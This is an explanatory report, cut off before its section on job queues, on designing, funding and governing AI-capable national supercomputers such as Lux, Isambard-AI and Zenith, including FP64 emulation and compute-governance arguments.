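# AI-optimised national supercomputers: designing them, sharing them and governing access to large-scale compute

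## What national supercomputers are for, and why AI is changing them

A national supercomputing centre is a publicly funded facility that runs very large computers for researchers across a country or region. University groups, government laboratories and some companies apply for time on its machines, log in remotely, and usually publish their findings. One of the best known is the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee, which belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE). According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025), the facility has installed seven flagship machines since 2004, and the last four (Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier) each ranked as the world's fastest in its time.

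Centres bought these machines mainly for simulation. Many of the newer ones use accelerators (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. AI runs on the same processors, so a machine built for physics can also train AI models. Several governments have also bought machines mainly for AI, often with company money. This has drawn the centres into compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to steer or oversee AI development.

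### Simulation, training and inference

A simulation works out how a physical system behaves from the equations that describe it. A climate program divides the atmosphere into cells, calculates how heat, air and moisture pass between neighbouring cells over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it has covered decades. Biologists use a similar step-by-step method to simulate atoms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that a team at Georgia State University used Summit to study how a group of proteins changes shape as it repairs a damaged strand of DNA. Rounding errors in one step carry over into the next, so many simulations need numbers with about 16 significant digits.

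AI training starts from data instead of equations. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program feeds the model examples, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and it tolerates coarse rounding because later adjustments make up for small errors in earlier ones. Inference means using a finished model on new inputs. The weights stay fixed and each request is small, but requests arrive at all hours and people expect an answer in seconds.

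Supercomputers serve a small part of science. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched the acknowledgements of published papers for mentions of supercomputers. Just under 1 per cent of all papers in 2024 mentioned one, six times the share in 2015. Just over three quarters of these papers were in chemistry, physics and astronomy, materials science, engineering and computer science. About 16 per cent of the supercomputing papers in 2024 also used AI methods, and far more of these applied AI to another field than tried to improve AI itself. Only about 1 per cent of AI papers acknowledged a supercomputer, which suggests that most published AI research uses smaller equipment. These counts are low because the keyword search missed roughly a third of the papers that had used a large machine.

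Scientists have a practical reason to want simulation and AI in one place. A simulation may take days, while a model trained on thousands of finished simulations can estimate the next result almost at once. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the American programme, described this plan at a public event. He said that the laboratories already run some of the world's best simulations and that their output can train predictive models. Some statistical evidence supports the combination. Bianchini and colleagues estimate that a paper using both AI and supercomputing has a 16 per cent chance of introducing a term that later papers take up, against about 5 per cent for a paper using neither. They warn that this does not establish a cause, since stronger research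 groups may have adopted both tools earlier.

### How to measure a machine and a job

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A job's total work is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. A machine that reaches one exaFLOP/s on the standard test is called exascale.

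A supercomputer's speed depends on the number format, so a speed quoted without its format is of little use. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits and gives the 16 digits of precision that many simulations need. FP8 uses 8 bits, which allow only 256 patterns, and FP4 uses 4 bits, which allow 16. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them per second. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists the speed of Lux, its new AI machine with just over 4,000 GPUs, as 317 petaFLOP/s at FP64, 20 exaFLOP/s at FP8 for training and 40 exaFLOP/s at FP4 for inference. The same hardware is 63 times faster at FP8 than at FP64.

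These are peak speeds, and no real job reaches them. Utilisation, the share of the peak that a job achieves, varies widely with the kind of work. The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by a test that solves a dense set of equations at FP64. China's LineShine, first on the list since June 2026, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on this test, about 80 per cent of its 2.736 exaFLOP/s peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A second test, HPCG, moves data through memory in the irregular way that many real simulations do. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine first in the world on this test too, at 22 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8 per cent of its peak.

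With these terms, the size of a training run follows from one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation × seconds

A training program might run for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, on 4,000 GPUs like those in Lux, each with a peak of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP8. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, it would perform 4,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Laws that place duties on the developers of large models also set thresholds in FLOP, so a centre can work out from its own records how close a job comes to a legal threshold. Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. At 20 per cent, the same machine would do half as much training in the same period.

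Centres grant computing time rather than FLOP, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour) or node-hours (one server, usually with several GPUs, for one hour). An allocation is a number of hours granted to a named project, with conditions attached. The 30-day run above uses 2.9 million GPU-hours, or 360,000 node-hours with eight GPUs to a server, as in Lux. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives Lux's yearly supply as 3.5 million node-hours and sets half of it aside for the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI programme. That run would therefore use about a fifth of the programme's annual share, and because it would occupy the full machine, everyone else would have to wait while it ran.

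### The main programmes

The Genesis Mission is the US effort to apply AI to science through the Department of Energy's (DOE's) 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires DOE to run a single platform that joins laboratory supercomputers and cloud systems with federal datasets, AI models and automated experiments. DOE now uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI. A month before the order, DOE had announced nine new supercomputers for three of the laboratories. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) notes that the announcements left out how much the partner companies would pay. The platform gives researchers commercial AI models as well as machine time, and in July 2026 DOE chose 278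 teams to use it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

Funding for Genesis is not yet settled. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that after one year about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar contributions. Congress had still not passed the programme's funding for 2027. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for DOE's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators had proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work.

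The European Union has two tiers of AI computing facility. The 19 AI Factories are AI-oriented public supercomputers with services that help researchers and small firms use them. AI Gigafactories are much larger, led by industry and supported by public money. The legal basis is an amendment to the regulation governing EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its partner states buy supercomputers. It came into force on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). In July the Commission invited bids for up to seven Gigafactories. The call closed on 12 November 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives early 2027 as the date for awards. EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time on the new sites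 instead of owning them outright.

The Gigafactories' headline figure of €30 billion consists of up to €10 billion in EU and national money and at least €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract from investors. However, the EU's own contribution in the first phase totals only €1 billion across all seven projects, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, also puts the sum committed so far at about €1 billion. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, a smaller project must start with at least as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory has now, and then triple its capacity. The larger projects must grow to at least four times that level.

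Britain's national AI Research Resource (AIRR) currently consists of two AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. The government's page on the *AI Research Resource* lists five hardware companies as partners (AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia) and offers a separate, faster access route for small and medium-sized firms. Switzerland has concentrated on one general-purpose machine, Alps, at the national centre in Lugano. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and is used for weather forecasting, physics and AI. Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025.

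Asian countries differ in their approach. Japan's Fugaku, which the research institute RIKEN runs in Kobe, has no GPUs. It is excellent for simulation and remains third in the world on the HPCG test, but it is poorly suited to AI. India subsidises researchers' and start-ups' hours on GPUs that private companies own. Governments elsewhere are also backing AI infrastructure. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks state-backed AI projects, 59 per cent of which are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024.

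### Public machines beside private ones

All of these programmes are small next to what companies have built. The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent by 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public datasets on AI hardware. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year over that period, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. Ownership is also concentrated within the private sector. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

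The figures for private sites below come from Epoch AI as of late November 2026. Epoch measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator from 2022. One H100 has a peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s at FP8, so Lux, at 20 exaFLOP/s, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 accelerators of the H100's generation.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
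|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | Public (EU and Germany) | about 24,000 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Public (DOE), with AMD | about 10,000 |

Colossus 2 is nearly 150 times the size of Lux. If the whole site worked on one job at the same utilisation, it would finish the 30-day run from the example above in about five hours, though in practice a company splits such a site among many jobs. Epoch AI's numbers are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and errors of that size do not change the comparison.

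The gap is also growing too fast for public procurement to keep up. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. DOE announced Discovery, Oak Ridge's next flagship, in October 2025 for delivery in 2028. The largest private site then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch projects one with 3.7 million in January 2028. A public centre that tries to match the leading companies will have missed its target before its machine arrives. Serving work that companies neglect is a more plausible aim, and several of the programmes above have in effect chosen it.

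### Why governments look to computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual framing of compute governance. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are files that people can copy and send anywhere, but chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that make them easier to govern. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, because their owner can stop others from using them. They are quantifiable, because anyone with access can count them and calculate what they can do. Finally, few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips made for outside customers in 2020, and it depends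 on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why a regulator would want to look at training as well as at how people use finished models. Running one copy of a model takes little computing power, and thieves or careless owners can spread copies widely. Training a leading model is much harder to hide, so oversight at that stage can reach a dangerous system before copies of it exist.

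They describe three uses of compute governance. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale, for example through cloud providers' reports of large training runs. Allocation means changing who gets computing power and for what, as when a government subsidises academic access or favours defensive research. Enforcement means acting against those who break the rules, for instance by cutting off their access to chips or requiring several parties to approve a risky run. They disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and some of the measures need technology that does not yet exist.

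Sastry and colleagues also describe weaknesses in this approach. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Some dangerous models are narrow and take little computing power to train. Developers may move or disguise their work, and close monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets or give too much power to whoever controls the chips. For these reasons, they recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing outside any controls. That is harder at a national centre than at a commercial AI site, because climate models and language models may run on the same GPUs in the same week, and the operator has to tell them apart before exempting the climate models.

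A national centre already does all three things on a small scale: it knows who its users are and counts their hours, decides which projects run, and can suspend accounts. It needs no new law to do this, whereas a government would usually need one to gain the same powers over a private data centre. But about four fifths of AI computing capacity is privately owned, so rules that applied only to public machines would miss most large training runs. Public centres are therefore better suited to allocating computing time and testing methods of oversight than to policing the most advanced AI.

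How much of even this a centre can do depends on decisions that it makes long before the first job runs. A contract that promises a company half the hours, for example, leaves only the other half to allocate. The questions come up in roughly this order:

1. Which processors should the centre buy, and how large should the machine be?
2. How can long training runs and round-the-clock inference share a machine with queued simulations?
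3. Who pays, and how many hours do companies get in return?
4. How should the centre divide the remaining hours among researchers and firms?
5. How should it separate open use, meaning unclassified and normally publishable research, from restricted use such as defence work?
6. What should it know about the largest jobs, and how can it check what users declare?
7. What can a government achieve with the machine as a tool of policy while it depends on a few foreign or private chip suppliers?

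## Choosing the processors and sizing the machine

A centre must first decide how much FP64 speed to buy for simulation and how much low-precision speed for AI. For years one accelerator could offer plenty of both, but chip makers are now removing FP64 circuits from their AI products. A centre that orders the fastest AI chip may therefore get a poor simulation machine and have to keep it for five or six years, the usual life of such a system.

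### Why AI chips favour short numbers

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a significand, which holds its digits. The circuit that multiplies two significands grows roughly with the square of their length. An FP64 significand has 53 bits, compared with 4 in the usual FP8 training format, so an FP64 multiplier needs well over a hundred times as much silicon. Designers of AI chips therefore give most of the space to matrix units (Nvidia calls them Tensor Cores), which multiply blocks of low-precision numbers in one step.

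*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's B200 accelerator at 4,500 teraFLOP/s (10^12 operations per second) for FP8 and 40 teraFLOP/s for FP64. Its successor, the B300, has only 1.3 teraFLOP/s at FP64. AMD has split its next generation into the MI455X for AI, with 5 teraFLOP/s at FP64, and the MI430X for science, which has much higher FP64 performance and should be available in 2027.

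Simulations generally need more numerical precision. If a program keeps seven digits and adds 0.01 to a running total of 1,000,000, the sum rounds back to 1,000,000, however often the program repeats the step. A climate model that adds tiny changes over millions of steps can lose heat or water in this way. Quantum chemistry has a related problem, because the energy of a reaction is a small difference between two large totals. Other fields need less precision. Many molecular-dynamics programs calculate the forces between atoms in 32 bits and keep only the running totals in 64.

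Even a program that needs FP64 accuracy may not need much FP64 speed. In many simulations the processor spends most of its time idle while data arrive from memory. What matters is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (FLOP per byte × memory bandwidth)

Adding two long lists of FP64 numbers takes one operation for every 24 bytes moved, or 0.04 FLOP per byte. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 340 FLOP per byte. The table applies the formula to the MI355X, which Lux and Zenith use, and to two newer AI chips. Their memory bandwidths are 8, 22 and 23.3 terabytes per second.

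| FLOP per byte | AMD MI355X | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 teraFLOP/s | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | 33 | 5 |
| 20 | 79 | 33 | 5 |

At 0.2 FLOP per byte, the newer chips are almost three times as fast because only memory speed matters. At 5 FLOP per byte, the MI455X is eight times slower than the older chip. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 kernels, the inner routines that do most of a program's work, from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks. Memory speed limited most of them on current AMD chips. They project that FP64 speed would become the limit for about 50 of the kernels on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. Kernels that reach that limit would not always run slower than they do now. By the formula above, Rubin would still beat the MI355X on any kernel below about 4 FLOP per byte, but the MI455X would do so only below about 0.6.

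### Emulating FP64 on AI hardware

Software can also build FP64 results out of short numbers. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, which multiplies matrices. In its original version, Ozaki I, the program takes four steps:

1. It scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, so that whole numbers can represent the entries.
2. It cuts every entry into slices short enough for the chip's 8-bit matrix units.
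3. It multiplies the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other. These products are exact, because they involve only small whole numbers.
4. It shifts each product to its proper place, adds them all up and converts the total back to FP64.

This is long multiplication with bigger digits. Hardware that accepts only two-digit numbers can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if each number is first split in two, into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifted into place, they become 6,720,000, 93,600, 190,400 and 2,652, which add up to the exact answer, 7,006,652.

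The work grows with the square of the number of slices. If every 8-bit slice uses one bit for the sign, the 53 bits of an FP64 significand need eight slices and up to 64 multiplications. In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025) store the sign only in the leading slice, so seven slices are enough and the arithmetic falls by 22 per cent.

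Ozaki II, a newer version, uses remainders instead of slices. For example, to multiply 23 by 17 with the divisors 7, 9 and 11, it first finds the remainders of 23, which are 2, 5 and 1, and those of 17, which are 3, 8 and 6. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 4 and 6. The only whole number below 693 (7 × 9 × 11) with those remainders is 391, the right answer. FP64 accuracy requires 15 or 16 divisors, and each needs just one matrix multiplication.

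Both versions have trouble with data that mix very large and very small values. The slices are whole numbers without an exponent, so the program must pad them with extra bits to cover the range. Covering the full FP64 range would take about 2,100 bits per number, which is far too slow. Schwarz and colleagues' software inspects the exponents before every multiplication, estimates how many bits the data require and chooses the number of slices to match. It passes the job to the chip's ordinary FP64 circuits if the data contain infinities or invalid entries, or if emulation would be slower. These checks add less than 10 per cent to the running time.

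### The dispute over emulation

Schwarz and colleagues at Nvidia argue that emulation is ready for everyday scientific use. They ran it through tests that other researchers designed to expose this kind of arithmetic. With the automatic fallback switched on, the results met the strictest of three accuracy grades, which limits the error in every entry. Emulation was up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on Nvidia's GB200 and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a card with little FP64 hardware. The method is part of Nvidia's standard mathematics library, so existing programs can use it without being rewritten.

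Satoshi Matsuoka, the longtime head of the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, goes further, arguing in a 2026 series of papers that emulating FP64 arithmetic with FP8 operations can replace FP64 hardware across scientific computing.

Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work at AMD, tested Ozaki II on three accelerators. The table shows the speed of emulated multiplication relative to each chip's own FP64 circuits. The emulation used 8-bit integers with 16 divisors on the MI355X and B200, and FP8 with 12 divisors on the GB300.

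| Rows and columns | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| 4,096 | 1.01 | 2.1 | 28 |
| 16,384 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 58 |

Emulation is faster only for large matrices, except on the GB300, where the native circuits are very slow. Emulation speeds up that chip 58-fold, from 1.1 to 64 teraFLOP/s, but the MI355X reaches 69 on the same problem without it. Emulation also needs more memory. At 40,960 rows, the two input matrices and the result occupy 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation with 16 divisors needs another 83. The B200 ran out of memory at that size.

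They found that emulated and native results agreed closely on ordinary matrices, and that the emulated results were identical to the last bit on all three chips, unlike the native ones. But when they rescaled the inputs in a way that should leave the product unchanged, emulation lost accuracy, and the results were badly wrong once the scaling factors ranged from about 2^-34 to 2^34. They used RIKEN's software with a fixed number of divisors. Nvidia's fallback is meant to catch such cases, and Schwarz and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they switched it off.

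Falling back to native FP64 helps only if the chip has enough FP64 hardware to run the program at a useful speed. On a GB300, a program that falls back from emulation runs at about 1 teraFLOP/s, roughly a thirtieth of the B200's native FP64 speed. Weak FP64 hardware makes emulation more attractive, but it also makes the slowdown larger when emulation fails.

The two companies' engineers roughly agree on the speed of large matrix multiplications but disagree about how much of science consists of them. Dense matrix multiplication did not dominate in ten of AMD's 11 test programs, and Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10 per cent of scientific computing. It doesn't help with updating a grid of cells, for example, because that involves no dense matrix multiplication. Even routines that suit emulation gain less than the headline figure. When Schwarz and colleagues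 used it in a complete matrix factorisation on the RTX Pro 6000, the gain fell from 13.2 times to at most 3.7 times.

Both companies have a commercial interest. Nvidia's new chips need emulation to show high FP64 performance, and the AMD paper recommends AMD's own MI430X, though it also judges AMD's MI455X unfit for general simulation. AMD's sample contains no quantum-chemistry program, and that field uses dense matrix multiplication heavily, so the 10 per cent figure is a poor guide for a centre with many chemists. On the evidence so far, emulation is a useful extra for some programs, but a national centre with a broad mix of users still needs native FP64.

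### Comparing real machines

Before comparing advertised FP8 speeds, buyers need to check whether the figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets recent accelerators skip half the multiplications when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Vendors often count the skipped operations, which doubles the advertised speed. Training normally uses dense matrices, where the shortcut does not apply.

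Isambard-AI and Lux are advertised at 21 and 20 exaFLOP/s, but Lux's dense speed is nearly twice as high because only Isambard-AI's figure includes sparsity. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) lists about 4 petaFLOP/s at FP8 for each of the machine's 5,448 GPUs, twice the dense speed of an H100. HPCwire's *UK's Isambard-AI Supercomputer Goes Online, Ranking 2nd Greenest Globally* gives a similar figure, 647 petaFLOP/s for the first 168 GPUs, or 3.9 each. The full machine's dense speed is therefore about 11 exaFLOP/s. For Lux, OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs it, counts 5 petaFLOP/s for each MI355X, about half AMD's rating with sparsity.

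An error of this size also matters for oversight. A 30-day run on all of Isambard-AI at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An official who started from the advertised speed would calculate 2.2 × 10^25 and might wrongly conclude that the job exceeded a legal threshold.

| Machine | Accelerators | FP64 peak (petaFLOP/s) | FP64 measured (petaFLOP/s) | FP8 peak, dense (exaFLOP/s) |
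|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | over 250 | 217 | about 11 (21 advertised) |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | 317 | 221 | 20 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | 2,056 | 1,353 | no FP8 hardware |
| JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | over 1,000 | 1,000 | about 48 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | planned for 2028 | – | – |
| Doudna, Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | planned for late 2026 | – | – |
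| FugakuNEXT, Kobe | Nvidia GPUs with Fujitsu processors | planned for about 2030 | – | – |

The GPU count for Lux comes from TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, which divided the machine's FP64 peak by the rating of one chip. JUPITER's FP8 speed is a similar estimate, based on 2 petaFLOP/s per accelerator. Frontier's peak comes from the June 2025 ranking in TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*.

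The planned machines differ in how much they rely on emulated FP64. Doudna, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, will use Rubin chips. Each has 33 teraFLOP/s of native FP64, and Nvidia quotes 200 teraFLOP/s for emulated matrix multiplication. Discovery will use the MI430X, which has FP64 in hardware. Both machines will be at DOE laboratories, so the department can compare the two approaches on real scientific programs and will not depend on either one alone. RIKEN has also chosen Nvidia GPUs for FugakuNEXT, a large change because its current machine has no GPUs.

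### What rank on the Top500 list leaves out

The Top500 test ranks machines by their FP64 speed, which AI hardware no longer needs. Isambard-AI and Lux scored almost the same, at 217 and 221 petaFLOP/s, although Lux has nearly twice the dense FP8 speed and, unlike Isambard-AI's chips, can also run FP4. Lux entered the list in 14th place in November 2026, with about a sixth of Frontier's score. Frontier is much better for FP64 simulation but has no FP8 hardware.

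A separate test called HPL-MxP runs most of the arithmetic at lower precision, then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy. Its ranking differs from the main list. In the June 2026 TOP500 results, El Capitan, at a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, led HPL-MxP with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, while China's LineShine, first on the main list, came fourth with 7.92. LineShine, which has no accelerators, ran only 3.6 times as fast with lower precision, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan. HPL-MxP is a better guide to AI hardware than the main list, though it still measures how fast a machine solves equations, not how fast it trains models.

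The mismatch will grow as FP64 disappears from AI chips. At the 1.1 teraFLOP/s that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured, 10,000 GB300s would deliver 11 petaFLOP/s through their native FP64 circuits. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the machine in 100th place in November 2026 had 22.7 petaFLOP/s. A centre with 10,000 GB300s, more than twice as many accelerators as Lux, would therefore miss the top 100.

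The list also misses most AI machines because their owners do not submit them. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993. In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the organisers explain that growth has shifted to large companies' "AI factories". A government that wants to know who could train a large model will therefore learn little from the Top500. A place in the top ten is also a bad target for a purchase, because it in effect means buying for FP64 performance.

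### Sizing the machine: the Isambard-AI case

The size of a supercomputer often depends on how much electricity the site can get. In July 2023 the British government asked supercomputing centres whether any could host a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol had up to 5 megawatts available because it was already preparing a site for another computer. It proposed 3,000 GPUs. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, who designed the machine, the government then asked for the largest system that would fit within the power limit. Nvidia and the supplier, HPE, fitted in 5,448 GPUs.

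The calculation is simple:

number of GPUs = site power ÷ (power per GPU, with its share of everything else × cooling overhead)

Five megawatts shared among 5,448 GPUs is about 920 watts each. The design team aimed for a cooling overhead below 1.1, meaning that cooling and power conversion would add less than 10 per cent to the computers' electricity use. That leaves roughly 830 watts per GPU for the chip, its companion processor, the network and storage. With an overhead of 1.5, the same five megawatts could have powered only about 4,000 GPUs.

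Space was also short. The site was a car park at a research centre on the edge of Bristol, with about 550 square metres for the computer, transformers, chillers and fences. The team chose a modular data centre, which arrives in factory-built sections, and liquid-cooled cabinets that hold 440 GPUs each. Planning permission for the site took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. The first module arrived on 11 March 2024. Workers assembled it in 24 hours, and the first 168 GPUs were running 15 days later.

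The hardware, building and plant cost over £200 million. Electricity and staff were to bring the total to more than £300 million over five or six years. The Next Web (2025) puts the government's funding at £225 million.

Work on the second and much larger phase went more slowly. The table compares the plans for three recent machines with what happened.

| Machine | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
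| Isambard-AI, first 168 GPUs | early users in May or June 2024 | in use from summer 2024 |
| Isambard-AI, full system | in production by the end of 2024 | full capacity in summer 2025 |
| Zenith | spring 2026 | official launch in June 2026 |
| Lux | first funded projects in October 2026 | open to users by November 2026 |

ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025) dates the inauguration to 17 July 2025, 21 months after the contract award instead of the 12 originally planned. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) puts construction at under 18 months and compares that with the usual three to five years from funding to deployment. Either figure is fast for a public project. The delay was still a disadvantage, because the team had picked the H100 generation in 2023 as the best available, and newer chips were on sale by the time the full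 machine opened.

Power limits will be tighter for centres that want much larger systems. JUPITER drew 15.8 megawatts during its Top500 run and Frontier drew 24.6, so either would need a site several times as large as Bristol's. A centre that expects to expand should secure the grid connection first, because a new high-voltage line takes longer to obtain than chips.

### One machine or two

Zenith, in Cambridge, is a single machine for both simulation and AI, and the University of Cambridge describes it as a platform that brings the two communities together. Its MI355X chips make this possible because each has 79 teraFLOP/s of FP64 and 5 petaFLOP/s of FP8. One of its early jobs was to retrain IceNet, an AI system that forecasts Arctic sea ice. TOP500 lists an unnamed Cambridge machine with the same processors at 34.8 petaFLOP/s. If this is Zenith, its peak speed implies a little under 600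 GPUs, about a seventh as many as Lux has.

A mixed machine suits a centre of this size. It needs only one set of staff and storage, and hours that the chemists leave unused can go to people training models. The government spent £36 million on the Cambridge expansion, which also supports a second national service for general scientific computing, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). But the plan relies on a chip that is good at both scientific computing and model training. AMD's next generation splits these jobs between different chips, so Cambridge may find it harder to repeat the purchase when Zenith wears out.

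Oak Ridge has instead placed an AI machine, Lux, beside its simulation machine, Frontier. Researchers can run a simulation on Frontier, write the output to a shared storage system of more than 600 petabytes, and use Lux to train a model on that output. Frontier's users keep their FP64 hardware, and the laboratory can replace each computer on its own schedule. It also got Lux quickly, a little over a year after agreeing with AMD to build it. However, the laboratory has a second system to run, and the split of capacity is fixed, since spare nodes on one machine do not help people waiting for the other.

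Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting simulation from oversight. Separate machines also make this somewhat easier, because most of a centre's AI work then runs in one place. The separation at Oak Ridge is only partial, because Lux has enough FP64 speed to run simulations too.

The laboratory's next flagship, Discovery, will again combine simulation and AI, and OLCF expects it to outperform Frontier in every part of the system. Waiting until 2028 gives DOE newer chips and a single large machine for projects that need both. But DOE must also fix the balance between FP64 and AI speed years in advance, even though the B300 lost nearly all of the B200's FP64 speed in a single generation. Oak Ridge can reduce that risk by using Lux to see what AI users run before Discovery arrives. A centre that can afford only one machine can't learn from an earlier system in this way, so a mixed machine with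 solid native FP64 is the safer choice.

### How a wrong choice shows

Idle accelerators are the most visible sign. Isambard-AI's £300 million over five and a half years comes to about £1.15 per GPU-hour at full use and £2.30 at half use. The University of Bristol reported in June 2025 that almost 60 research projects had used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the first phase since January, about 15 per cent of the roughly 640,000 that its 168 GPUs could have supplied. Testing and other users may have taken up part of the rest, and a new service needs time to find users. A similar figure a year after the full machine opened would be worrying.

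Simulation programs that cannot move to the new machine are harder to spot. Some run only on ordinary processors. Others use Nvidia's programming tools, and their owners must adapt them to run on AMD chips. If the centre has not paid for that work, the queue for the old machine grows while the new one has free nodes, and the centre has to keep both machines running.

A program can also run badly after it has been moved. On a chip with little FP64, it may keep the few FP64 circuits fully occupied while the matrix units, which take up most of the silicon, sit idle. The usual monitoring tools report the GPU as busy because they record only whether a program is running. A centre has to compare the job's FLOP/s with the chip's peak in the same number format to find the problem.

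The opposite mistake is to buy FP64 capacity that nobody uses. AI researchers then wait longer for each training run, and those who can pay for commercial clouds leave. Their departure shifts the remaining demand towards simulation, which the centre can mistake for evidence of what its users wanted from the start.

A centre can easily detect most of these problems before it signs the contract. It can take the programs that used the most hours in the past year, measure their arithmetic intensity and their share of dense matrix multiplication, and run them on a few sample nodes with emulation on and off. It should do the same with the AI jobs it hopes to attract, because records from an old simulation machine contain few of them.

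## Running AI work on a machine built for batch jobs

Most national centres run their machines as batch systems, where users submit jobs and collect the results later. This works for simulation and, up to a point, for long training runs, but much other AI work does not fit this arrangement. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano has published an unusually full account of adapting such a machine, Alps, including what its engineers built, what broke and what they have yet to solve.

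### How the queue works

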